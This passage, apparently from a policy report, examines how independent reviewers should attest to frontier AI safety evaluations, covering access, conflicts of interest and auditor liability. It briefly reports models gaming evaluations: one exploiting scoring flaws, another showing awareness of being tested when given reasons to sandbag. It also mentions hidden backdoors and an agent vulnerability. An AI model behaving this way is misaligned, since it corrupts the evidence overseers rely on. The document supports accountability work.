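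### How hard the reviewer tried

The effort testers put into an evaluation can greatly change its result. OpenAI cites a cyberattack exercise by the UK's AI institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that reports of such results call the score a lower bound. The software around the model also affects the result, since a model may finish a long task only if that software saves its progress and lets it retry.

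Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. But the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the estimate fell to about six hours when METR discounted those runs. OpenAI therefore wants reports to explain how evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases affected the score.

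An attestation needs to state more than "we found no sandbagging." When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to hide its abilities, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. That suspicion is a reason to doubt how far the reassuring result extends to ordinary use.

Reviewers also need to report statistical uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which reflects how the score might vary if the test used different but similar questions. For M, a score of 52% on 200 questions has an interval of about 45% to 59%, entirely below the 60% cutoff, while a score of 58% has an interval of 51% to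 65%, which includes the cutoff. A reviewer can tell readers whether the whole interval is below the cutoff without publishing the score.

### Access in three parts

The terms "full access" and "appropriate access" are vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for whole audits.

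| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its written reasoning, use a version that doesn't refuse, and switch filters off | Dual-use topics in the training data, the model's instructions and tools, how its safeguards work, and bare assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Also a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests, and more about tool settings | At least 20 business days |
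| AL3 | Also see and change its internal states | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly within developers' reach. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried AL3's access to a closed model's internal states. In practice, outside evaluators could get much less time than AL1 calls for. They had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

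A reviewer should report each part separately, though the levels are convenient shorthand. A developer might let a reviewer retrain M but allow only five days, and neither "AL1" nor "AL2" would describe that access correctly. One kind of access also can't reliably replace another. For example, a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Charnock and colleagues expect a reviewer who can't look inside the model to have great difficulty finding it, even with all the training data.

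The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the first version of AEF-1, updated on December 4, 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that evaluators see, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's own test results and any known weaknesses, and that they be able to retrain the model if its users can. Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't specify when each method of access is necessary. A reviewer who wrote that the work on M met AEF-1's access condition would be judging that the access was sufficient, and readers would still need to know what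 access the evaluators had to decide whether they agreed.

### What model reports leave out

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The interpretation group includes some demanding questions, such as what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong and whether anyone notable disagreed with it. All the information must be in one document, so that readers don't have to assemble it.

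A developer may rely on an attestation in place of any detail it reasonably believes would be harmful to publish, including one that STREAM doesn't flag as sensitive. The model report and the attestation must both cover *that specific information*, so a general remark about outside review isn't enough. For M, the reviewer would have to write, for each missing description, something like "we have seen the description of how the developer improved M's answers, and it is complete".

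*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met five of 19. The best practices from all three combined at least partly met 16 of 23. None included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion.

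The three developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed. The graders had helped write the standard, though they let the companies dispute the grades. Their case studies are more persuasive than the totals because they show how an omission changes what a reader believes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one right answer. A reader would have concluded that o3 had made no progress. But when the test's designers later used their recommended version, in which a model must find all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

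Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others, although the experts took a harder version of one test. These omissions didn't protect any secret. Developers may not think to include such details, so a reviewer needs a checklist even when the developer cooperates.

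### The developer's assurances and the developer's edits

Under ISAE 3000, the reviewer must ask the client to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows about. The reviewer then checks this and any other important assurances against the rest of the evidence, and considers whether the signer is likely to know the facts. The client signs as close as possible to the date of the report so that the assurances are current. If it refuses, the reviewer must reconsider the client's integrity and the reliability of everything else it has provided.

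An AI attestation should list the important assurances and mark each one as checked or unchecked. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This yes-or-no assurance is useful because it could be false only if an employee lied or was mistaken. But it is only as informative as the internal tests, and a developer that had run just one easy test on the model could honestly give the same assurance.

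METR's four criteria from its work with Anthropic cover most of what readers need to know about redactions. The statement should also disclose any part the reviewer played in the developer's own testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders sometimes help developers design evaluations. Experts who had designed the test of M would be reviewing their own work if they later attested to it.

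ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, but OpenAI's playbook doesn't include this request. The playbook's list of what reports should contain is written for people who run tests and covers testing well, but it has no item for redactions, unchecked assurances or the right to publish. A report could therefore include everything on the list without showing whether OpenAI could have blocked a bad result.

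### When the statement stops applying

ISAE 3000 requires the reviewer to consider events up to the date of the report. After that, the reviewer need not keep looking, but must respond if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report. This rule works for last year's accounts because they stay the same. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change even during a 20-day review, in which case the developer releases a different version from the one the reviewer tested.

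Which changes matter depends on the claim. If the reviewer tested M with its filters off, a later change to the filters doesn't affect the result, but it could invalidate a claim that the filters work. New laboratory tools or further training would affect a claim about M's abilities. A better prompting method could too, even though it wouldn't change M.

The claim that M scored below 60% in September will remain true, but the score becomes weaker evidence about M's danger as people find better ways to use M. The statement should therefore give a date after which readers shouldn't use it to judge that danger. Accountants' rules wouldn't oblige the reviewer to look for relevant changes, so the statement should also specify who will report them and where the reviewer will announce a withdrawal.

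### A weak statement about M, rewritten

Suppose the developer announces, "An independent expert confirmed the model is safe." The reader doesn't know who the expert is, which model they examined, what they did or what "safe" means. The statement would be literally true even if the expert were a friend of the chief executive who had only chatted with M for an hour.

The left column below is a full replacement with invented facts. It takes the narrower approach of giving assurance on M's score, and claims less about M's danger than the original did.

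| The statement | What the addition tells the reader |
|---|---|
| "This is an independent assurance report on M, version 0914, which the developer plans to release on October 19, 2026. We tested a variant that the developer had trained not to refuse, with all filters off." | The result concerns M's abilities and is no evidence that the filters work. The tested variant differs slightly from the public model. |
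| "The developer claims that M scored below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Its safety framework treats such a score as ruling out threshold T, meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon." | The claim is about a score. The link from the score to real danger is the developer's. |
| "The developer published the 60% cutoff in March, before it tested M. Science undergraduates score 60% on the same questions." | The developer didn't move the cutoff to suit M, and the cutoff corresponds to a known level of human skill. |
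| "We did not examine chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that the developer uses only internally, or M with its laboratory-planning tool, which was not ready." | A customer who plans to use the tool needs another review. |
| "For 20 business days we could query M, read its written reasoning and retrain it on our own data. We could not inspect its internal states. We read the developer's full results for this test and summaries of its other biology tests." | The reviewer could try to train hidden skills out into the open, but couldn't look for them inside M. It relied on the developer's summaries of the other tests. |
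| "We wrote the 200 questions, and the developer has not seen them. We ran them 20 times with web search. Two specialists spent 150 hours improving M's answers, and scores had stopped rising by the end. We read 400 answers for refusals, cheating and signs that M recognised the test." | The low score probably isn't due to a lack of effort. The developer couldn't have trained M on the questions. |
| "We tested M from September 14 to October 9 and signed this report on October 16." | The reviewer knew nothing about later events. |
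| "The developer assured us in writing that no internal result contradicts ours, and that version 0914 has the same abilities as the tested variant. We checked the second assurance on a public biology test. We could not check the first." | If the developer hid a higher score, the reviewer wouldn't have known. |
| "At the developer's request, we removed one paragraph on how we improved M's answers. The removal is justified and does not affect our conclusions." | Something is missing, and the reader knows what it concerns and who wanted it out. |
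| "The developer paid us a fixed fee of $400,000 before testing began. We have no other business with it. It could ask for redactions but could not block publication." | The reviewer had a client to please, but a bad result would also have been published. |
| "In our opinion, the developer's claim about M's score is fairly stated in all material respects (reasonable assurance). The 95% confidence interval is also below 60%." | The reviewer did enough work to make a material error about the score unlikely, and M wasn't just under the cutoff by luck. |
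| "On the basis of the checks described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that M deliberately underperformed (limited assurance). We give no conclusion on whether M could help a novice in a real laboratory." | The reviewer is less sure that M was trying, and hasn't found that M is safe. |
| "One of our four specialists believes that the test has too few questions on practical technique to rule out T. The others disagree. Her view does not affect our conclusion about the score." | Experts who saw the questions dispute how much the score proves about T. |
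| "Do not rely on this report as evidence about T after April 16, 2027, or after the developer retrains M or gives it new laboratory tools. The developer must tell us of such changes within five days, and we will post a notice on our website." | The reader knows when to stop relying on the report and where to check. |

Unlike the weak statement, this one gives an insurer grounds to ask for a review of the planning tool or to charge more until one is done.

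The developer might object that hardly anyone will read fourteen rows, and that news reports will still use the word "safe". The reviewer could make such reports less likely by writing the headline: "M scored below its developer's cutoff on one biology test; we did not assess whether it is safe." The contract could require the developer to use that sentence whenever it mentions the review.

### When an item is itself dangerous to publish

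Suppose the reviewer finds that M does poorly on the test overall but outperforms experts on one stage of making a pathogen. A complete attestation must state that exception, but naming the stage would tell attackers what to use M for. ISED advises evaluators to analyse what people could infer from what they share, and to decide separately what to give the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer.

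The reviewer has several substitutes for the dangerous detail, and each makes the statement less credible in a different way.

| Substitute | In M's case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A broader category | "One of the six stages we tested" | Readers can't tell how important the stage is, and health agencies can't prepare for it |
| A range | "Between 100 and 200 hours of specialist effort" | A wide range can hide a weak test or a result close to the cutoff |
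| A description or an invented example | How experts wrote and checked the questions, with a harmless question of the same form | Readers have to trust that the example resembles the real questions |
| A second cleared reviewer | A government institute reads the details and publicly confirms that the omission is justified | Readers have to trust another body that they can't check |
| Delay | The reviewer names the stage after the developer has blocked that kind of help | Readers make decisions without the detail in the meantime |

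A range is more credible if the reviewer sets it before seeing the results. Otherwise the reviewer, or a developer with influence over the wording, can pick whichever range looks best. With a range of 50% to 60%, scores of 52% and 58% would be reported identically even though only the first has an interval entirely below the cutoff. The reviewer can avoid this ambiguity by also stating whether the interval is entirely below the cutoff, which would be of little use to an attacker.

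The value of a second reviewer depends on how independently it works. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly accept an important omission one time in five. If they make their mistakes independently, both will accept it 4% of the time. If the second reads the first's notes and never sees the evaluation questions, both could accept it close to 20% of the time. The public statement should specify what the second reviewer read and who chose that material.

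Vague wording, like a missing statement, gives the secret away if reviewers use it only for bad news. To avoid this, they would have to use the same broad categories for every model, which would make the harmless statements less informative too.

The reviewer must keep the exception whichever of these substitutes they use. "M is below the cutoff, except at one of the six stages we tested" is vague but true. Shortening it to "M is below the cutoff" would lead readers to believe the reviewer found nothing of concern. If publishing even the vague version would endanger people, the reviewer should withhold the public statement and report the finding to a government body that can act on it.

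## Who chooses, pays and can restrict the reviewer

Developers can influence reviewers through selection, payment, future access and control over publication, and any of these can bias a statement even if nobody lies. The sample statement about M disclosed that the developer had paid a fixed fee and couldn't block publication. A reader would also want to know who picked the reviewer, and whether the reviewer needs the developer's permission to examine the developer's next model.

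### How honest reviewers produce biased statements

A developer that chooses its reviewer can get a favorable statement without pressuring anyone, because honest reviewers disagree. Suppose ten qualified reviewers examine the same evidence about M, and three sincerely conclude that M is below T. If the developer can guess which three, it can hire one of them, and the public will read a statement that the other seven would have refused to sign. A developer can get a similar effect by deciding which members of a reviewer's team may work on the project, or which of the developer's employees the team may interview.

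Payment matters most where the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose M clearly answers 116 of the 200 questions correctly and gives another ten answers that a marker could call either way. The cutoff is 60%, or 120 correct answers, so M is over it if the marker accepts five of the ten and under it if the marker accepts three. Both decisions are defensible, but a firm that hopes to keep the contract may find the reasons for accepting three more persuasive.

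A reviewer that takes no money from a developer may still need an invitation to examine the developer's next model. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in and, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, said that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings, and their motive was arguably public-spirited, since a harsh report could leave the next incident without any outside investigation. But the concern would still tend to soften what they wrote.

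Whoever controls publication can change the impression a report gives without changing its findings, for example by moving a serious finding from page one to page nine. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, though they said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions.

A reviewer can be independent of the developer in one of these ways but not the others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

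### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much these arrangements can matter. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). This was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

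Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants had the new system and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
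2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

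Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, with suspiciously many just under the legal limit. Since some plants really did comply, auditors must have passed more than 29% of the readings that were over the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

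About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also faced the harshest penalties, because the regulator reserved closure and disconnection from electricity for readings far above the limit.

### Which part of the package worked

Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so Duflo and colleagues can attribute the more honest reports and the lower pollution to the package as a whole. They can also largely rule out that the new system attracted more honest firms, because some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year) and reported more truthfully at plants under the new system.

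The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants received them all together. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks are a weak deterrent, since a reputation for leniency brings in business. And if the fee is too low to pay for the samples, random assignment doesn't help. So the results don't show that central payment alone, or random assignment alone, would make AI reviewers more accurate. They do give reason to doubt rotation, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were passing so many dirty plants.

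In Gujarat, better incentives made auditors more truthful within two years. This result also bears on an older argument, which Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

A second reviewer could check the work on M by rerunning a random fifth of the tests. But without an agreed measure of "meaningful help to a novice", an accuracy bonus could reward only work that someone else can repeat.

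### The evaluators' letter and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI developers should not own or govern these evaluators. The evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also want evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed at first, and Reuters counted over 200 by mid-October.

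On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Tom's Guide points out that the two already ran a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore seems to fail the letter's condition on commercial ties, unless the joint business is too small to count as "significant". A damaging report could harm that business, which Accenture may fear losing more than the evaluation contract. Arthur Andersen similarly had a second reason to keep its audit client Enron happy, because it also sold Enron consulting.

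AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic chose Accenture partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will evaluate other developers.

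Critics have also questioned the independence of the non-profit evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. He also describes people moving between AI companies, funders and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for example, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at Longview, a philanthropic adviser.

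These links don't show that any particular report is biased. If the common funders do influence evaluators, the evaluators could be as likely to overstate a danger as to excuse a developer. The more practical worry is that a developer could hire three evaluators with the same funders and similar training and get much less than three independent opinions.

### What a narrow agreement can hide

According to Mowshowitz, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed argue that the structure of its November agreements with four assessors makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident.

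Their argument doesn't require a dishonest assessor. Suppose a developer knows that M misbehaves only when it has access to the company's code. It could invite one team to study M's training and another to examine the quality of its tests, and offer neither of them the records of M's work on the code. Both teams could then publish accurate and reassuring reports. OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

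One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after OpenAI's chief executive had publicly promised much more. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI had dismissed the researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, fair or not, could make current employees more cautious with assessors.

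The researchers object to what the agreements allow. Their objection isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the boundaries to conceal something, but an outsider couldn't tell whether it had. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) weeks before signing. The paper warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the access they need.

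### Why developers want control

Developers worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. An evaluator who worked inside Anthropic and then inside OpenAI would know a good deal about how both companies train their models. Reuters reports that the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident, and METR had two security incidents in 2026.

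A developer also has a legitimate reason to choose its reviewer, since it knows which skills it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, lists extra expertise among the benefits of third-party assessment. Reviewers' independence would be of little use if a lottery assigned network engineers to judge M's answers on virology.

Control over a review can also make developers willing to show more. No law required OpenAI to admit METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face break-in. It planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers pointed out gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set on the last visit. They praised the access they eventually got. OpenAI might have offered less if it could not have redacted anything.

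These are good arguments for removing real secrets and for checking evaluators' skills, security and conflicts of interest, but weaker ones for approving a whole report. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't asking to approve the full text. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. A new firm may well misread a log, but Anthropic could respond by publishing a reply next to the report. A right of approval would also let it block a correct report.

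The difficult cases are those where a reviewer needs secret information as evidence. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. In one such case, Anthropic showed METR the computing figures for Opus 4 but kept them from the public.

### What the remedies fix

| Remedy | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
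|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Payment by the developer under review | Future access |
| Assignment by an outside body | Selection by the developer | Future access, if the developer can refuse |
| Right to publish without approval | The developer's veto | Future access |
| Right to say that a redaction matters | Redactions that mislead readers unnoticed | The developer's control over the published evidence |
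| Review by a public institute | Payment by the developer | Access, which the developer or a government can withdraw |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) combines pooled funding with assignment. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company, into a fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. The plan also calls for rotating assessors and giving them a protected channel for reporting interference. Because a formula sets the contribution, a developer couldn't reduce it after a bad report, though it could leave the scheme if membership were voluntary. The sums also look small beside the Accenture deal, in which Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year. If developers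 still pay directly for most evaluation, most evaluators will still have developers as clients.

Assignment requires a pool of reviewers to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms for 473 plants in its first year, but very few organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons. The precautions against leaks would shrink the pool further. If an evaluator embedded at one developer can't work at another, it has fewer alternatives and more reason to keep its current host satisfied.

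METR has the right to publish on Anthropic without approval, which removes the most obvious form of control. But METR and Redwood's account of their OpenAI report suggests that reviewers still hold back to protect their future access. A developer could reduce this pressure by signing a contract for several years of access before the first review begins, but it would then have to keep admitting the reviewer even if it came to dislike them.

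Apollo has the right to explain why a redaction by OpenAI matters, which lets it warn readers but not show them the evidence. Suppose Apollo concluded that OpenAI's monitors would probably catch a misbehaving model, and OpenAI removed the detection rates. Apollo could tell readers that they can't assess the conclusion without those figures, but they still wouldn't know whether the monitors caught 60% of attempts or 99%. The AI Evaluator Forum wants a time limit on the redaction process. Limiting how long the redactions themselves last would go further, because later readers could check whether they had been necessary.

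Public institutes don't need a developer's fees, and they can find flaws a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using, and the institute's demonstration worked about half the time. But both institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so they too need the company's cooperation to see its next model early. Governments can also restrict access. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the Trump administration had blocked American developers from passing models to Britain's AI Security Institute, and lifted the block only in the autumn of 2026.

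## How liability and professional regulation give attestations weight

A reviewer who is independent of the developer can still be careless, and readers of the attestation can't check the work. They have more reason to trust the signature if the reviewer would be penalized for signing a false statement. For this to work, the reviewer must stand to lose more from a false signature than they would gain, someone must be likely to discover it, and the reviewer must not control whoever imposes the penalty.

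Let $B$ be what the reviewer gains by signing a false statement, $q$ the probability that someone discovers it, $s$ the probability that discovery leads to a penalty, and $L$ the size of the penalty. The threat deters a reviewer who cares only about money if

$$q \times s \times L > B$$

Suppose a clean statement about M would bring the reviewer $2 million of further work. If the chance of discovery is 10% and half of the discovered cases end in a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to outweigh that gain. A reviewer with assets of $10 million can't pay that much, and raising the penalty further would not add any deterrence. Raising the chance of discovery to 60% would deter the reviewer, because the expected loss from a $10 million penalty would then be $3 million. The formula also covers carelessness, where $B$ is the money saved by skipping part of the review.

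### Whether reputation is enough

An auditor that approves false accounts can lose its reputation even without a court ruling, and Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a strong reputation to lose. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, so the firm as a whole had strong reason to refuse to approve Enron's false accounts. But the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron for much of their own income and standing.

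Andersen had also survived an earlier scandal. In June 2001, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined it $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion, but most clients stayed. Clients did leave after Enron went bankrupt that December. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to help the firm's roughly 85,000 employees, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

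The loss of reputation was a severe punishment, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the criminal charge. The prospect of losing it hadn't prevented the false opinions. Strausz's model of a certifier tempted by bribes predicts the collapse but not the decision that led to it, because it treats the certifier as a single person protecting their own future. An AI evaluator could have the same weakness if a team leader's career depended on a single developer.

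Bankruptcy exposes many false accounts, as it did Enron's, because a company that keeps losing money eventually runs out. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* gives the example of First Brands, a car-parts supplier that collapsed with more than $10 billion of concealed debt six months after the audit firm BDO gave it a clean opinion. BDO defends its audit and says it didn't know about the hidden financing. If M is above T, no comparable event forces that fact to become public.

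### Who can sue an auditor

Lawsuits are an alternative to reputation, but courts have mostly limited them to people the auditor knew about. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired a public weigher, who overstated the weight. New York's highest court let the buyer recover the overpayment from the weigher, even though the buyer hadn't hired him, because the weigher knew the buyer would rely on his certificate.

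The same judge, Cardozo (1931), gave a lender less protection in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer and given it 32 signed copies to show others. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. A jury awarded the lender $187,576, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, but Cardozo's court held that accountants did not have to pay third parties for mere negligence. He reasoned that one blunder could otherwise expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Accountants remained liable to third parties for fraud, and gross negligence could be evidence of fraud.

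Many American states have since adopted a middle rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable to the limited group of people they intend to guide, or know their client intends to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. An auditor who knows that a company wants the report for a bank loan may therefore owe a duty to the bank, even without knowing which bank.

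In Britain, the House of Lords took a similar position in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, whose audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and took the company over. It then claimed that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000 and that the auditors had been negligent. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. The law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise a company's managers, and the auditors hadn't prepared the report to help anyone decide whether to buy. E-lawresources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* adds that the auditors didn't know that Caparo existed or what it was using the accounts for.

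Courts are more likely to find a duty of care when the reader and the reader's purpose are known. In 2000, an appeal court held that accountants who report on British solicitors' handling of clients' money owe a duty of care to the Law Society, which oversaw the profession (Maitland Chambers' *The Law Society v KPMG Peat Marwick & Ors* summarises the ruling). By the same reasoning, a reviewer who addressed the statement about M to a named regulator or insurer would take on more legal risk than one who addressed it to nobody in particular.

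American securities law goes furthest in protecting people who have no contract with the accountant. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy newly registered shares can sue the accountant who certified the accounts in the registration documents. They don't have to prove intent, but the accountant can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably. Investors must also trace their shares to those documents, a requirement that the law firm Skadden (2026) expects to become a focus of litigation. Those who can't may sue under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, but they must show that the accountant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

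Shareholder suits against auditors are slow but occasionally succeed. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that, after six years in court, Deloitte agreed to pay $34 million to shareholders of Scana, a utility that had abandoned a nuclear power project. The settlement was one of the largest in an auditor class action in a decade.

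### Why the public is usually left out

| Rule | Who can sue | What they must show | Position of a stranger harmed through M |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | The client, or someone in a relationship close to a contract | Negligence | Excluded, except for fraud |
| Restatement, section 552 | A limited group the reviewer meant to guide | Negligence and justified reliance | Excluded, unless a law created the duty to protect the public |
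| *Caparo* | A reader the auditor had in mind, for a known purpose | Negligence | Excluded |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of shares traceable to the registration | A material error | Excluded, having bought nothing |

Under the exception in the second row, if a statute imposes a public duty to supply the information, the Restatement extends liability to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A law requiring AI audits could therefore widen the class of people who can sue, if it specified whom the audits were meant to protect.

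All of these rules concern people who lost money. Courts are readier to protect people who are physically injured, as those whom M helps to injure would be. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. But in 1995 the House of Lords had found no such duty when a marine surveyor let a damaged ship, the *Nicholas H*, sail and it sank with its cargo. The surveyor worked for a non-profit body that classifies ships for safety, and the Lords worried that liability would make such bodies defensive.

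A victim of M would be in a weaker position than the passenger. The inspector's certificate allowed one aircraft to fly with one passenger on board. The reviewer's statement could lead to an epidemic only if the developer decided to release M and a criminal decided to misuse it, and a court might hold the developer or the criminal responsible instead of the reviewer.

### The PIP breast implants

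From 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under European law, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its products. TÜV Rheinland's staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too.

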